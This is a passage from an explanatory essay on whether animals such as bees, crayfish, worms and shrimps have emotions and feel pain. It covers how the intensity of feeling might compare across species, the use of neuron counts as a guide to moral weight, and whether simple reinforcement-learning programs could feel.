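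The basic effect has been replicated at least once. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa, 2017) cites a second experiment on honeybees that found a bias after agitation but not after treatment against Varroa mites.

Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts a pessimistic bias as confirmation that a dog is anxious should accept the same conclusion about a bee, though they make no claim about what bees feel. Someone who is sure that shaken bees are not anxious could instead conclude that the test is weaker evidence about dogs than people had thought. We may have other reasons to think dogs feel anxious, such as the similarity of their brains to ours, but then much of our confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

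### Bumblebees given unexpected sugar

Lars Chittka's group at Queen Mary University of London looked for a positive state in bumblebees. In an experiment published in 2016, 24 bees learned to find sugar solution under a card of one colour, such as blue, on one side of an arena, and only water under a card of another colour, such as green, on the other side. On their way in to the test, half of them received a tiny drop of stronger sugar solution. All the bees then met cards with colours and positions between those two. The bees that had drunk the drop went to the middle card sooner, as if they were more optimistic.

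In another experiment, a device trapped each of 35 bees for three seconds, as a spider waiting on a flower might. Bees that had just drunk the unexpected sugar went back to foraging sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the sugar's benefit in both tests.

Baracchi and colleagues think a simpler explanation is enough. Sugar makes bees more motivated to look for food, and a motivated bee accepts a less promising flower. The bees' bodies warmed up after the sugar, as those of motivated foragers do. The London group had compared flight speeds and found no difference, but Baracchi and colleagues reply that the arena was only 61 centimetres long and that bees fly at four to five metres per second. A bee at full speed would cross it in about a seventh of a second, so a difference would be hard to detect. They also question the drug results, because earlier work on bees had found that reward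 signals depend on octopamine, not dopamine, and because the drug meant to block octopamine acts mainly on serotonin.

One of the London group's checks is evidence against a general increase in appetite. They trained another 24 bees on a single blue card, then showed them cards that did not lie between a good and a bad one. Sugar did not change how soon these bees approached or how many cards they tried, though it should have if it made bees eager to try anything. Baracchi and colleagues could still argue that a motivated bee becomes less choosy about things that partly resemble a known source of food, which the experiment does not rule out.

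The bee's state could also be a motivation and an emotion at once. Hunger is a motivation, and in humans it feels unpleasant. Anderson and Adolphs note that some researchers call it a "homeostatic emotion", and that hunger in flies makes the neurons that detect sugar more responsive. Calling the bee's state a motivation is more cautious, but it leaves open whether the state feels like anything.

### Stressed crayfish

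Baracchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pascal Fossat's team gave crayfish electric shocks and then put them in an underwater plus-shaped maze, with some arms lit and others dark. The shocked crayfish avoided the lit arms. Stressed rats similarly avoid the exposed arms of a plus-shaped maze, and Fossat's team called the crayfish's behaviour "anxiety-like". When the team gave them chlordiazepoxide, a drug doctors prescribe for human anxiety, the crayfish stopped avoiding the lit arms.

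The drug can change behaviour by acting on receptors that are common in animal nervous systems, whether or not the change comes with a feeling. So although people who take such drugs say they feel less anxious, the result does not establish that the crayfish did. It does show that the crayfish had more than a fixed dislike of light, since their avoidance depended on both their recent history and their chemistry. Baracchi and colleagues warn more generally that such chemical signals are not the same as emotional experiences, even if no emotional experience occurs without them.

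The insect and crayfish experiments together make it hard to believe that these animals act only by reflex. They support the claim that emotion states, as Anderson and Adolphs define them, can be very simple. Whether feeling can be equally simple depends on which parts of an emotion produce the feeling, and the main theorists disagree about that.

### Felt emotion in old parts of the brain

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought basic emotions come from brain circuits below the cerebral cortex. *Cross-Species affective neuroscience decoding of the primal affective experiences of humans* (Panksepp, 2011) describes seven emotional systems that mammals share. According to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, he wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from ordinary English words, but he believed that many animals consciously experience these emotions in some way.

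One of the seven is PANIC, also called GRIEF, which makes a young animal cry when it loses contact with its mother. If Panksepp was right, the woman's grief contains an old feeling of separation distress that she shares with a lost puppy. On his view, her memories, her dread of the birthday and her thoughts about herself are added to that feeling. Human emotions would then be simple feelings with more parts added, and the simple feelings would be conscious even without those parts.

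Panksepp's main evidence was that electrically stimulating particular places deep in an animal's brain produces organised rage, fear or play, and that animals will work to start or stop the stimulation. This is good evidence that the circuits have valence, in the sense that they make the animal seek or avoid something, but weaker evidence that the animal feels the emotion. When researchers stimulated the amygdala in people, for example, most showed bodily changes without reporting fear. That result does not refute Panksepp, because he gave more importance to structures further down, in the midbrain.

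Another neuroscientist, Bjorn Merker, argued that consciousness depends primarily on the upper brainstem rather than the cortex. He based this partly on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with little or no cerebral cortex. Feinberg and Mallatt (2019), in *Subjectivity "Demystified"*, report that such children show strong emotional behaviour, as do mammals after researchers have removed their cortex. If these children feel what they seem to feel, an emotion can occur with almost nothing from the cortex. The cortex would then add detail, including a clear idea of what the emotion is about.

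A sceptic can reply that smiling and crying are only behaviour, and that some of the children have a little working cortex. These children can't tell anyone what they feel, so the evidence is of the same kind as we have from animals, though many people will find it more persuasive. Even if Merker was right, his argument concerns the vertebrate brainstem, which insects lack. A defender of insect feeling would have to show that some part of the insect brain does the same job.

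### Fear as something the thinking brain adds

Joseph LeDoux, who spent much of his career studying how rats learn to fear a sound, came to think "fear" was the wrong word for what he was studying. He prefers the term "survival circuits" for the systems that detect danger and organise a response. These circuits, which rats and humans share, can work without consciousness. He reserves "fear" for a conscious experience, which he thinks arises when higher cognitive systems represent what is happening to oneself, drawing on memory and on signals from the survival circuits.

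LeDoux holds that human fear differs in kind from what a survival circuit does, although the circuit contributes to it. A fly under a shadow has something like the circuit, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it has whatever else human fear requires. He says nobody should infer human fear from freezing or fleeing, though he doesn't deny that animals may feel something.

The cases of amygdala activity without reported fear support this theory's claim that the circuit alone is not enough for a feeling. They do not show that a feeling needs a representation of oneself, since the missing ingredient could be much simpler. Paul and colleagues describe the same dispute about higher-order theories in general, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents that state. Critics object that this would deny consciousness to many animals. Some defenders accept that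 consequence, while others reply that the representation could be simple enough for animals to have. Simplifying the representation brings the theory closer to allowing very simple feelings.

Lisa Feldman Barrett also thinks emotions require something extra, but for her it is a concept. In her view, the brain constantly registers how the body is doing, which gives rise to *affect*, a general sense of being comfortable or uncomfortable, calm or worked up. The brain turns affect into anger, fear or grief by categorising it with concepts learned from experience and other people. The same tight chest might be fear before an exam and excitement before a wedding.

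Barrett would say that if we took the concepts away from the woman's grief, what remained would be unpleasant and draining, but it would not be a simpler grief. Emotion therefore differs in kind from affect, even though affect is one of its ingredients. An animal without the relevant concepts would not feel even a little grief, though it could still feel bad, and worse at some times than at others.

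Barrett doubts that each emotion has its own circuit, and points out that even defensive behaviour varies with the situation. Flies freeze or flee depending on their walking speed, which is at least consistent with this view. Defenders of emotion circuits can answer that one state may cause different actions in different conditions, as when an octopus hides from a distant threat but flees from a near one.

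Part of this disagreement is about terms. In *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, a debate with Barrett, Adolphs distinguishes emotion states from experiences of emotion and concepts of emotion. A fly could have emotion states without the other two. The remaining disagreement is about humans, particularly whether a person who lacked the concept of anger could be angry or would only feel bad and agitated.

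Anderson and Adolphs see the human additions as extensions of features that other animals already have. They discuss three candidates: deliberate control over one's emotions, the ability to report them, and emotions that arise without a present stimulus. The woman can hold back tears at work, say that she is sad, and dread a birthday that is months away. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* similarly treats the difference between species as partly one of degree. A human emotion can have many different causes and affect many kinds of behaviour at once, while insect behaviour is more stereotyped.

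### When feeling began

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for an ability that could mark the point in evolution at which animals had become conscious, and they propose *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features, such as a certain scent with a certain colour, predicts something good, even though neither predicts it alone. It can remember the link across a gap in time, build further learning on it and change its behaviour when the outcome becomes more or less valuable.

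Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this kind of learning needs several capacities, including integrated perception, memory, a flexible system of values and a way for the animal to tell itself apart from the world. They think these capacities together are enough for minimal consciousness. The learning is only a marker of consciousness, so an animal that has it is probably conscious, but one that lacks it might still be.

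According to their theory, an animal that has only reflexes and simple learning differs in kind from one that has passed the transition. Bees and humans have both passed it, and humans have many added parts. Feinberg and Mallatt divide animals in a similar way. They attribute feeling to vertebrates, to arthropods such as insects and spiders, and to octopuses and squids, and they date its first appearance to between 560 and 520 million years ago. They exclude most worms. Their requirements for a conscious brain include perhaps more than 100,000 neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has 302.

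Feinberg and Mallatt treat learning as a sign of good and bad feeling because they think an animal that reacts to a reward or punishment, and later shows by complex behaviour that it remembers it, "must have felt" it. That is the weakest step in their argument. A record that an odour led to quinine could change what a bee does next even if the quinine never tasted bad to the bee. They also cite the bumblebees' response to ambiguous cards as evidence of feeling, so doubts about that experiment also weaken their case for insects. Ginsburg and Jablonka can answer the objection about memory better, because they don't rely on memory alone. But they still need to show that the capacities behind open-ended learning are enough for feeling, and not merely for clever behaviour.

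The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that there was any such threshold. He thinks experience evolved gradually, as animals became better at sensing the world, acting as a single agent and treating events as good or bad for themselves. These abilities can also develop separately. One animal might perceive a great deal and evaluate little, while another might have something like moods but only a dim awareness of its surroundings. If he is right, there was no first animal that felt, and human emotion differs from the simplest feeling both in degree and in having more parts, with a long series of intermediate animals between them.

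The building blocks of emotion fit this picture, since they come in degrees and some animals have only a few of them. But they are features of emotion states, and someone who thinks feeling is all-or-nothing can accept that those states evolved gradually without accepting that feeling did.

The two evolutionary views differ most clearly over animals like the roundworm. It has lasting states such as roaming, moves towards some things and away from others, and can learn simple associations, but nobody has shown that it can learn in the open-ended way Ginsburg and Jablonka describe. They would say it lacks the marker and we have no good evidence that it feels. Godfrey-Smith's view allows that it might have a trace of experience, or be a borderline case.

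## Does a simpler mind feel less strongly?

A simple feeling can be stronger than a complex one in the same person. A toothache doesn't require memories or thoughts about other people, but it can feel far more intense than mild nostalgia for a childhood home.

Species with more complex minds might still have a wider *intensity range*, the span from the worst to the best that a creature can feel. An orchestra can play more quietly than a lone trumpet, but its loudest sound is louder than the trumpet's. Similarly, a human's worst experience might be far worse than a bee's, even though many human experiences are mild.

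Jason Schukraft examined the claim in *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* (2020), published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping people and animals. He distinguishes the range of intensity possible for an animal from its "characteristic" range, which covers the experiences common in its species. Suppose that pigs and chickens can both reach any intensity from −100 to +100, but that pigs commonly range from −90 to +90 and chickens only from −10 to +10. Pigs would then usually have more to gain or lose than chickens.

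### What feelings do for an animal

Schukraft starts with evolution. Pain makes animals avoid injury, and pleasure makes them seek food and mates. Feelings may also help an animal weigh hunger against fear and learn from experience.

The animal advocate Matt Ball has suggested that an insect's most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft replies that such a faint feeling would motivate poorly. A defender of Ball could answer that only relative strength matters. If all of a fly's feelings are faint, a faint pain can still outweigh an even fainter hunger.

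Schukraft doubts that this answer is coherent. We would find it strange if someone in extreme pain had no wish to escape it, or if someone would do anything to avoid a mild pain. If insects feel very little but still act on what they feel, someone has to explain how the strength of their motivation came to differ from the strength of their feelings.

The human examples compare strong and weak feelings in one kind of brain, so they don't show how strong a feeling a fly needs before it will act. Even if Schukraft is right, an insect's pain only has to be strong enough to motivate it, and that could be much weaker than the worst human pain.

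Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggests instead that the firing of a few pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. This assumes that the intensity of pain depends on the share of an animal's pain neurons that are firing, and that small brains are more likely to have a large share firing at once. Schukraft finds little evidence for either assumption. He adds that an animal whose feelings were always extreme would be too distracted to make good decisions.

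An animal's way of life may matter as much as the size of its brain. Short-lived animals have less time to benefit from what pain teaches them, so some researchers suspect that they are less sensitive to it. Predators pick out injured prey, so hunted species may have evolved to feel less pain, or only to hide it better. In social species, signs of pain can bring help. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary*, Schukraft's short version of the review, mentions a suggestion that human childbirth hurts so much because signs of pain bring help, not because babies have large heads. The evidence offered is that marmosets have an even tighter fit between head and pelvis. These ideas are speculative, but if any of them is right, two equally complex animals could have different intensity ranges.

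### How thinking can relieve pain or make it worse

Schukraft argues that cleverness is a bundle of separate abilities, and that most of them could make pain either stronger or weaker. If so, cleverer animals may not suffer more, though many people expect them to.

| Ability | How it might make pain milder | How it might make pain worse |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the past and imagining the future | The animal remembers that it recovered last time | The animal dreads a pain that has not started |
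| Understanding reasons | A person knows that an injection will protect them | A person thinks that their pain is unjust |
| Forming beliefs about pain | The animal expects the pain to end soon | The animal believes that the pain will never end |
| Self-awareness | The animal can think of itself as free from pain later | The animal fears its own death |

Research on people supports some of these effects. A familiar pain hurts less than a new one, and anxious anticipation can make people more sensitive to pain. People also judge a pain to be more severe when they think it is unfair, though researchers have not established that the unfairness causes the difference. In one study, people who were better at ignoring irrelevant information were less sensitive to experimental pain. Animals that can't deliberately turn their attention elsewhere may therefore feel pain more strongly.

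Learning ability could also affect how strongly an animal feels pain. An animal that learns quickly might need only mild pain to learn, while a slower learner might need stronger pain. Schukraft calls this idea entirely speculative, because learning may depend more on how regularly two events occur together than on how much one of them hurts.

The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggests that animals with a basic sense of time and self may be worst off. They might dread pain without being able to tell themselves that it will end. If so, pain would be worst in minds of middling complexity. Schukraft thinks this group could include many birds and mammals.

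Some of these effects may apply only to ordinary pain. A person in agony can't easily think about something else, so the ability to redirect attention might make everyday pains milder without changing how bad the worst pain can be.

### Whether more emotions mean stronger feelings

Schukraft is more confident that emotional complexity generally goes with a wider range of intensity. An animal that can feel grief or shame has ways of suffering that other animals lack. Some of these emotions may be worse than any physical pain, and others may add to physical pain or amplify it.

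His main example is depression. In a 2011 study, people with severe depression lost about 80 per cent of their wellbeing on average, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain or discomfort. But a measure of wellbeing reflects how long a condition lasts and how much of life it affects, as well as how bad it feels at any one moment. Depression could therefore reduce wellbeing more than pain does without being more intense.

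Relationships can also make both good and bad feelings stronger. Schukraft notes that many of the best human experiences involve love, and that social animals suffer when they are isolated. But company can also make pain milder. Female mice have chosen to stay close to a mouse in pain, and the mouse in pain then showed less pain behaviour.

He allows that some physical pains may be so intense that they crowd out everything else. If an animal without complex emotions can feel pains like that, then adding grief or shame would make strong suffering more common but would not make the worst suffering any worse. Even if a simple animal can't grieve, something else might hurt it as much as grief hurts a person.

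### Why there is no good measure

Schukraft found no good objective measure for comparing how intense feelings are across species. Measuring intensity is hard even among humans, since the same mild stimulus can cause one person intense pain while another barely notices it.

Fast rhythms of brain activity called gamma oscillations are one of the more promising signs of how intense pain is. They vary with how much pain people report, and similar activity seems to accompany pain in mice and rats. But a stronger rhythm during worse pain does not show how a rat's pain compares with a person's.

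Researchers can also measure what an animal will give up to get or avoid something. If a rat will press a lever fifty times to leave one cage but only ten times to leave another, the first cage is probably worse for the rat. The number of presses doesn't show whether leaving the first cage matters as much to the rat as leaving a cold room does to a human.

Other kinds of behaviour are hard to compare even between closely related species. Mice urinate in a new place to mark it with their scent, while rats do so out of fear. Researchers have built scales of facial expression for rats, mice, rabbits, horses and piglets, but nobody has a way to compare one species' scale with another's. Composite scores based on bodily signs such as heart rate and sweating are not yet reliable enough for clinics to use on human patients.

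Despite these problems, Rethink Priorities tentatively concludes that humans and other mammals feel with a similar range of intensity. Mammals share much of the brain circuitry and chemistry involved in pleasure and pain, and they often behave alike when frightened or hurt. This is reasonable evidence against a very large difference between humans and pigs, but much weaker evidence about bees, whose brains are organised differently.

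### Range and resolution

The evolutionary biologists Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat the ability to feel, and the intensity of feeling, as traits with both benefits and drawbacks for an animal. In 2025 they distinguished an animal's intensity range from its *resolution*, or how finely it can tell apart intensities within that range. For simplicity, they describe the range by the most extreme intensity the animal can reach.

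Imagine that we could measure every creature's pain on one scale, and consider three creatures:

| Creature | Worst possible pain | Number of steps | Size of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 3 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 0.3 |

Creatures A and B have the same range of pain, but B can distinguish a hundred levels within it and A far fewer. If a wound gets slightly worse, B may notice a difference while A feels the same pain as before. Creature C can also distinguish a hundred levels, but its worst pain is weaker than the mildest pain A can feel. An animal that makes fine distinctions between pains may therefore suffer much less than one that makes crude ones.

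The example also shows why behaviour is a poor guide to range. If the same injuries put B and C on the same steps, and each creature always avoids the higher step, they will make the same choices even though B's pain is always ten times as intense as C's.

Alonso thinks that present evidence can support at most a ranking of intensities of feeling. He declines to define resolution as the number of steps per unit because that would require measurable distances between intensities, and nobody has a scale for measuring those distances.

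In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver describes a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher Henry Shevlin, between two accounts of what happens when an animal becomes able to make finer evaluations. On the "compression" account, the animal's range of intensity stays the same but is divided into more steps, while on the "expansion" account the range widens. A more complex brain would have a wider range only if the expansion account is right, and Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer it.

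### Can the simplest sentient animals feel extreme pain?

Alonso and Schuck-Paim consider four possibilities for the first animals that could feel, each combining a low or high range with a low or high resolution. They do not claim to know which is correct. Alonso guesses that very simple sentient animals, such as segmented worms, have both a low range and a low resolution. He doubts that a mouse and a primate differ much in how intensely they can suffer, because he thinks their brains differ mainly in the systems for thinking.

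They doubt that the simplest sentient animals feel extreme pain, mainly because of the energy it would probably require. In vertebrates, more intense pain tends to involve more widespread brain activity, which uses more energy. An animal with few possible responses may also have little use for extreme pain, since a weak signal can be enough to trigger a drastic escape.

They add that if the first sentient animals could already feel extreme pain, then this capacity must have been almost fully developed when feeling first appeared. They accept that this could have happened if even the simplest feeling needs a fairly complex brain. Simple animals might also have feelings that are very strong but poorly differentiated.

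Schukraft's argument that faint feelings would not motivate an animal is compatible with Alonso's guess, because an animal's pain could be strong enough to hold its attention and still be far weaker than human agony. But the argument does seem to conflict with the claim that weak signals can trigger drastic action, and the two sides disagree about whether a barely noticeable feeling could be enough to motivate an animal.

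Readers raised several objections in the online discussion. One reader questioned the link between energy and intensity. The evidence mostly compares stronger and weaker pains in the same individual, which doesn't show that an animal with less brain activity than a human feels less pain. A simple brain might need less energy to produce extreme pain. Alonso acknowledged that the link was only a working hypothesis.

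Alonso and Schuck-Paim define their categories of pain by reference to human experience, but they partly judge an animal's pain by how far it disrupts what the animal is doing. Another reader pointed out that a pain might take priority for a shrimp, making it stop everything else to escape, and still be weaker than a human pain that has the same effect. Alonso agreed that behaviour alone isn't sufficient and said that the two also consider evidence from neuroscience, painkillers and evolution.

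Evolution might also produce more pain than an animal needs. Once pain is strong enough to work as an alarm, stronger pain might neither help nor harm the animal, so it could persist by chance. According to a reply in the discussion of *When feeling is worth it*, this is possible but not the default, because more intense feelings probably have disadvantages of their own. The reply depends on that assumption, which remains unproven.

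### Asking first whether an animal feels

In 2026 Alonso and Schuck-Paim turned these ideas into a procedure, which they run with the help of a large language model. The first step is to classify the claim that an animal is sentient as plausible, contested or incoherent. It makes sense to ask how intense the animal's pain could become only if its sentience is at least a serious possibility. The next steps are to collect evidence, propose an upper limit on that intensity and look for the best case against the conclusion.

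The chance that an animal feels anything is often confused with how strongly it feels. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a worm feels anything need not think that its pain is 10 per cent as strong as a human's. If the worm does feel, its pain might be slight or severe.

The procedure assumes a low upper limit unless there is positive evidence for a higher one. Alonso and Schuck-Paim present this as a rule for scientific estimates and say that people deciding how to treat animals may still have reason to be cautious. But since nobody can measure intensity across species, evidence of extreme pain is hard to get for any animal unlike us. A low estimate may therefore reflect the lack of a method more than how mild the animal's pain is.

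Alonso personally thinks that the capacities behind feeling, such as memory and learning, vary continuously, but that having any feeling at all is all-or-nothing. Either something feels good or bad to an animal or nothing does. He compares this with astronomers being 70 per cent confident that a planet orbits a distant star, although the planet either exists or doesn't.

When a reader pressed the point, Alonso accepted the usual consequence of a sharp line, that one of two almost identical animals could feel while the other did not. The planet example, like the case of the coma patients, shows only that a fact can be definite while the evidence is uncertain. It doesn't show that there is a sharp line. The two-stage procedure can be used even if Alonso is wrong, because someone who believes in borderline cases could add them as another possible answer at the first stage.

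### Neuron counts

Some writers have proposed the much simpler method of counting neurons. A human has about 86 billion and a chicken about 220 million, a ratio of roughly 390 to one. If the value of a given improvement in welfare is proportional to an animal's neuron count, helping one person counts as much as helping about 390 chickens by the same amount. *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, would get about one 285-millionth of the weight given to a human.

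The philosopher William MacAskill suggested neuron counts as "a very rough heuristic" in a draft of a book, and the blogger Scott Alexander has used them to compare cows with chickens. Both want to estimate an animal's *moral weight*, which is how much its good and bad experiences should count in a decision. Neither claims that neurons matter in themselves. Shriver assumes that moral weight depends only on conscious experiences that feel good or bad, so a neuron count is useful only as evidence about those experiences.

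Neuron counts are attractive in practice because researchers can measure them in principle, and because they rank humans above chimpanzees, chimpanzees above dogs, and dogs above chickens, as most people would expect. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Shriver also notes that a ranking by cuteness would match many of our intuitions about animals, so matching those intuitions is weak evidence for neuron counts.

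Supporters could argue that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and that intelligence makes suffering matter more, but both steps are doubtful. A brain's power also depends on how its neurons connect and how fast they work, and bees do surprisingly clever things with few neurons. And most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test.

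A second argument is that more neurons produce more intense feeling. Some studies of people have linked greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in certain areas. But in people with chronic pain, researchers most often find that areas associated with pain have shrunk.

Brain scans don't support a simple count either. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used a computer program to detect acute physical pain from brain activity with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The program had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others. Shriver concludes that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.

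He also imagines replacing one direct connection in a network of eight neurons with a chain of five more, each of which fires whenever the one before it fires. The network now has 62.5 per cent more neurons but turns the same inputs into the same outputs, so it is hard to believe that any pain it produced would be 62.5 per cent worse. A supporter of neuron counts can fairly reply that evolution tends to remove useless neurons, so real brains rarely contain such chains. But neurons can be useful without making pain worse. They might control a larger body, improve eyesight or increase the resolution of pain.

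A third argument is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for any ability that matters to its welfare. Rethink Priorities accepts this but points out that researchers can test for many of those abilities directly. It recommends using neuron counts only as one measure among several.

For neuron counts to indicate how intensely an animal feels, the total number of neurons would have to reflect the number in the circuits for good and bad feeling. Extra neurons in those circuits would have to widen the range of intensity, not just allow finer distinctions within it. The relationship would also have to hold between species whose brains are organised differently.

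Even then, we would need to know how maximum intensity rises with the number of neurons. If it rises in direct proportion, the human maximum is about 390 times the chicken's. If it rises with the square root, the ratio is about 20, and if it rises with the logarithm, the ratio is only about 1.3. We could not learn which is right by counting neurons more accurately.

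## Could a very simple program feel a very small amount?

Some computer programs are simpler than a roundworm's nervous system, yet they learn from something that resembles pleasure and pain. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward or punishment after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Tomasik (2014) argues in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that even the programs of that time had a very small but nonzero ethical importance.

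He supports this conclusion in two ways that are easy to confuse. The programs may have a tiny amount of feeling if feeling comes in degrees, or there may be a tiny chance that they feel at all if it is all-or-nothing.

### How a program learns from reward

Imagine a corridor of three squares: a start, a middle and a goal. A program moves along it one square at a time. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 for any other move. For the start and the middle, it stores an estimate of how much reward lies ahead, and both estimates begin at zero. After each move, it calculates a *prediction error*:

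δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *V*(*s*) is its estimate for the square it left, and *V*(*s*′) is its estimate for the square it entered. The number γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The error is therefore what the program received, plus what it now predicts, minus what it predicted before. The program then adds a fraction of the error to its estimate for the square it left. If γ is 0.9 and the fraction is one half, the first three runs go like this:

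| Run | Error on entering the middle | Error on reaching the goal | Estimate for the start afterwards | Estimate for the middle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

On the first run, the program predicts no reward, so the error at the goal is 1. On the second run, it predicts half of the reward, and the error at the goal falls to 0.5. There is also now an error of 0.45 when the program enters the middle, before it receives any reward. If the goal gave no reward on the fourth run, the error there would be −0.875. A program in a maze with several routes can use estimates like these to choose its next move.

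### The parallel with animal brains

Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the midbrain, where some cells release the chemical dopamine in short bursts. An unexpected reward causes a burst. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue instead. If the reward then fails to arrive, the cells fire less than usual. Tomasik bases the following argument partly on this parallel:

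1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many operations relevant to wellbeing a mind carries out and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs carry out simplified versions of some important operations in animal brains.
3. These operations are relevant to the wellbeing of whatever carries them out.
4. So these programs deserve a very small but nonzero degree of ethical consideration.

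(Tomasik uses "sentience" for any conscious experience.)

The third step is necessary because a shared operation need not matter morally. People and calculators can both add, but nobody worries about a calculator's welfare. Tomasik thinks reward is different because it gives a program goals, which it can achieve or fail to achieve.

But Tomasik suggests that pleasure corresponds to the reward, *r*, rather than to the prediction error, δ. His reason is that after training, dopamine responds mainly to the cue, while people get most of their pleasure from the reward itself. On the third run in the corridor, *r* is still 1, although the error at the goal has fallen to 0.25. If the program enjoyed anything, it might enjoy the goal as much as before while learning less from it.

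The program would also have to be conscious, and Tomasik tries to show how little some theories of consciousness require. He imagines a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. At each moment, it finds the reading that moves its reward furthest from the usual level and broadcasts it to the rest of its program. It stores these broadcasts and can report them later. This design roughly fits global workspace theory, and Tomasik considers the robot "marginally sentient".

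Tomasik is less willing to attribute consciousness to a program that checks a stored word labelled "mood" and prints "smile" if the word is "happy" or "cry" if it is "sad". This program reflects on its own emotions in a crude sense, but he would not call it appreciably conscious.

Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly, which has about 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more than a program for each step of learning. But a computer can carry out thousands of steps in the time a fly takes for one, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Tomasik admits that he made up the figure for the fly. He adds that there are about ten billion billion insects and far fewer graduate students, so the welfare of insects is a vastly greater concern.

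### Would the feeling be good or bad?

Even if a program felt something, it would be hard to tell whether the feeling was pleasant. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a simulated box that learns to balance a pole. It receives 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the box is close to the centre, −1 when either drifts, and −1,000 when either drifts too far. Applying such penalties to an animal would be cruel.

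If we add 1,001 to every reward, the three values become 1,001, 1,000 and 1. As long as every run lasts the same number of steps, the best sequence of moves stays the same, because every sequence gains the same total. The program now receives only positive numbers, but it behaves exactly as it did when it received only penalties and zeros. It would be strange if this change turned suffering into happiness.

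The sign of the reward does matter if the program can end a run early. It would learn to stop as soon as possible if rewards were negative, and to continue if they were positive. But Tomasik doubts that this difference separates pain from pleasure, since pain would still hurt someone who knew exactly when they were going to die. He prefers the idea that bad experiences are those an agent tries to escape and good ones are those it seeks. That doesn't settle whether the box's experience would be good or bad either, because seeking an upright pole and avoiding a falling one are the same behaviour.

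### A small feeling or a small chance of feeling

Tomasik's argument assumes that sentience comes in degrees, which many philosophers reject. Near the end of *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he answers them by using the probability of sentience instead of its degree. Someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing should still allow some chance that the programs are conscious, so the programs would matter a little "in expected value".

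Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If the unit is the badness of one human burn, the expected total for a million identical programs is a million, multiplied by the chance that they feel, multiplied by how bad the feeling is for each program if they do.

| What we believe about the million programs | Chance that they feel anything | What each feels if they do | Total if they do | Expected total |
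|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each certainly has a tiny feeling | Certain | A millionth of a burn | 1 burn | 1 burn |
| There is a tiny chance that they all have a full feeling | 1 in 1,000,000 | A full burn | 1,000,000 burns | 1 burn |
| There is a modest chance that they all have a small feeling | 1 in 10 | A hundred-thousandth of a burn | 10 burns | 1 burn |

The expected total is one burn in every row, but the rows describe very different situations. If each program certainly has a tiny feeling, there are a million tiny feelings. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that all million programs suffer as much as a burned person, and otherwise none feels anything, then there is almost certainly no feeling, and the expected total comes entirely from that remote possibility.

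The programs share a single chance of being conscious because they are identical, so a theory that implies one is conscious implies that all are. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that none felt anything would be only about 37 per cent.

The difference affects what a cautious person should do. Someone who thinks that severe suffering matters most can ignore programs that never feel more than a millionth of a burn, but not a small risk of a million full burns. Someone who thinks it reasonable to ignore very remote possibilities would make the opposite choice. (The table also assumes that a million tiny feelings can add up to one large one, which is a separate question.)

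If the programs have only a small chance of feeling, a better theory of consciousness could show that they feel nothing, which would remove the concern. If they definitely have tiny feelings, a better theory might change our estimate of the amount but would not reduce it to zero. Tomasik accepts that the two approaches could therefore lead to different practical conclusions.

### Medium confidence in a shrimp

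When people discuss how to protect animals, they also confuse how likely an animal is to feel pain with how much it feels. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging whether an animal can feel pain, and rate their confidence that each is met by the quality and reliability of the evidence. They have high or very high confidence that true crabs meet five of the eight. The evidence is weaker for some other crustaceans, such as penaeid shrimps.

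Veit (2022), in *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, praises this work but suggests a different reading of the results. He thinks sentience itself may have evolved gradually. He says we should treat penaeid shrimps as having "quasi-sentience", rather than have medium confidence that they are sentient, and that the law could protect animals according to their degree of sentience.

Veit may be right that sentience varies by degree, but our confidence that an animal is sentient doesn't measure how much it feels. Suppose two species of shrimp have identical nervous systems, but researchers have studied only one of them closely. They will be more confident that the species they studied is sentient, although both feel the same. A new experiment could raise their confidence in the other species without changing how much those shrimp feel.

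Veit's proposal would have better support if researchers had thoroughly tested a species and found that it clearly had some of the relevant abilities but not others. That would be good evidence that the species has only part of what crabs have, whereas medium confidence may just mean that nobody has done the experiments.

The two readings can also lead to different laws. If there is an even chance that a shrimp feels pain as a crab does, a legislator might reasonably require full protection as a precaution. If the shrimp is certain to feel half as much pain as the crab, half the protection might be enough.

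### What it might be like to be a thermostat

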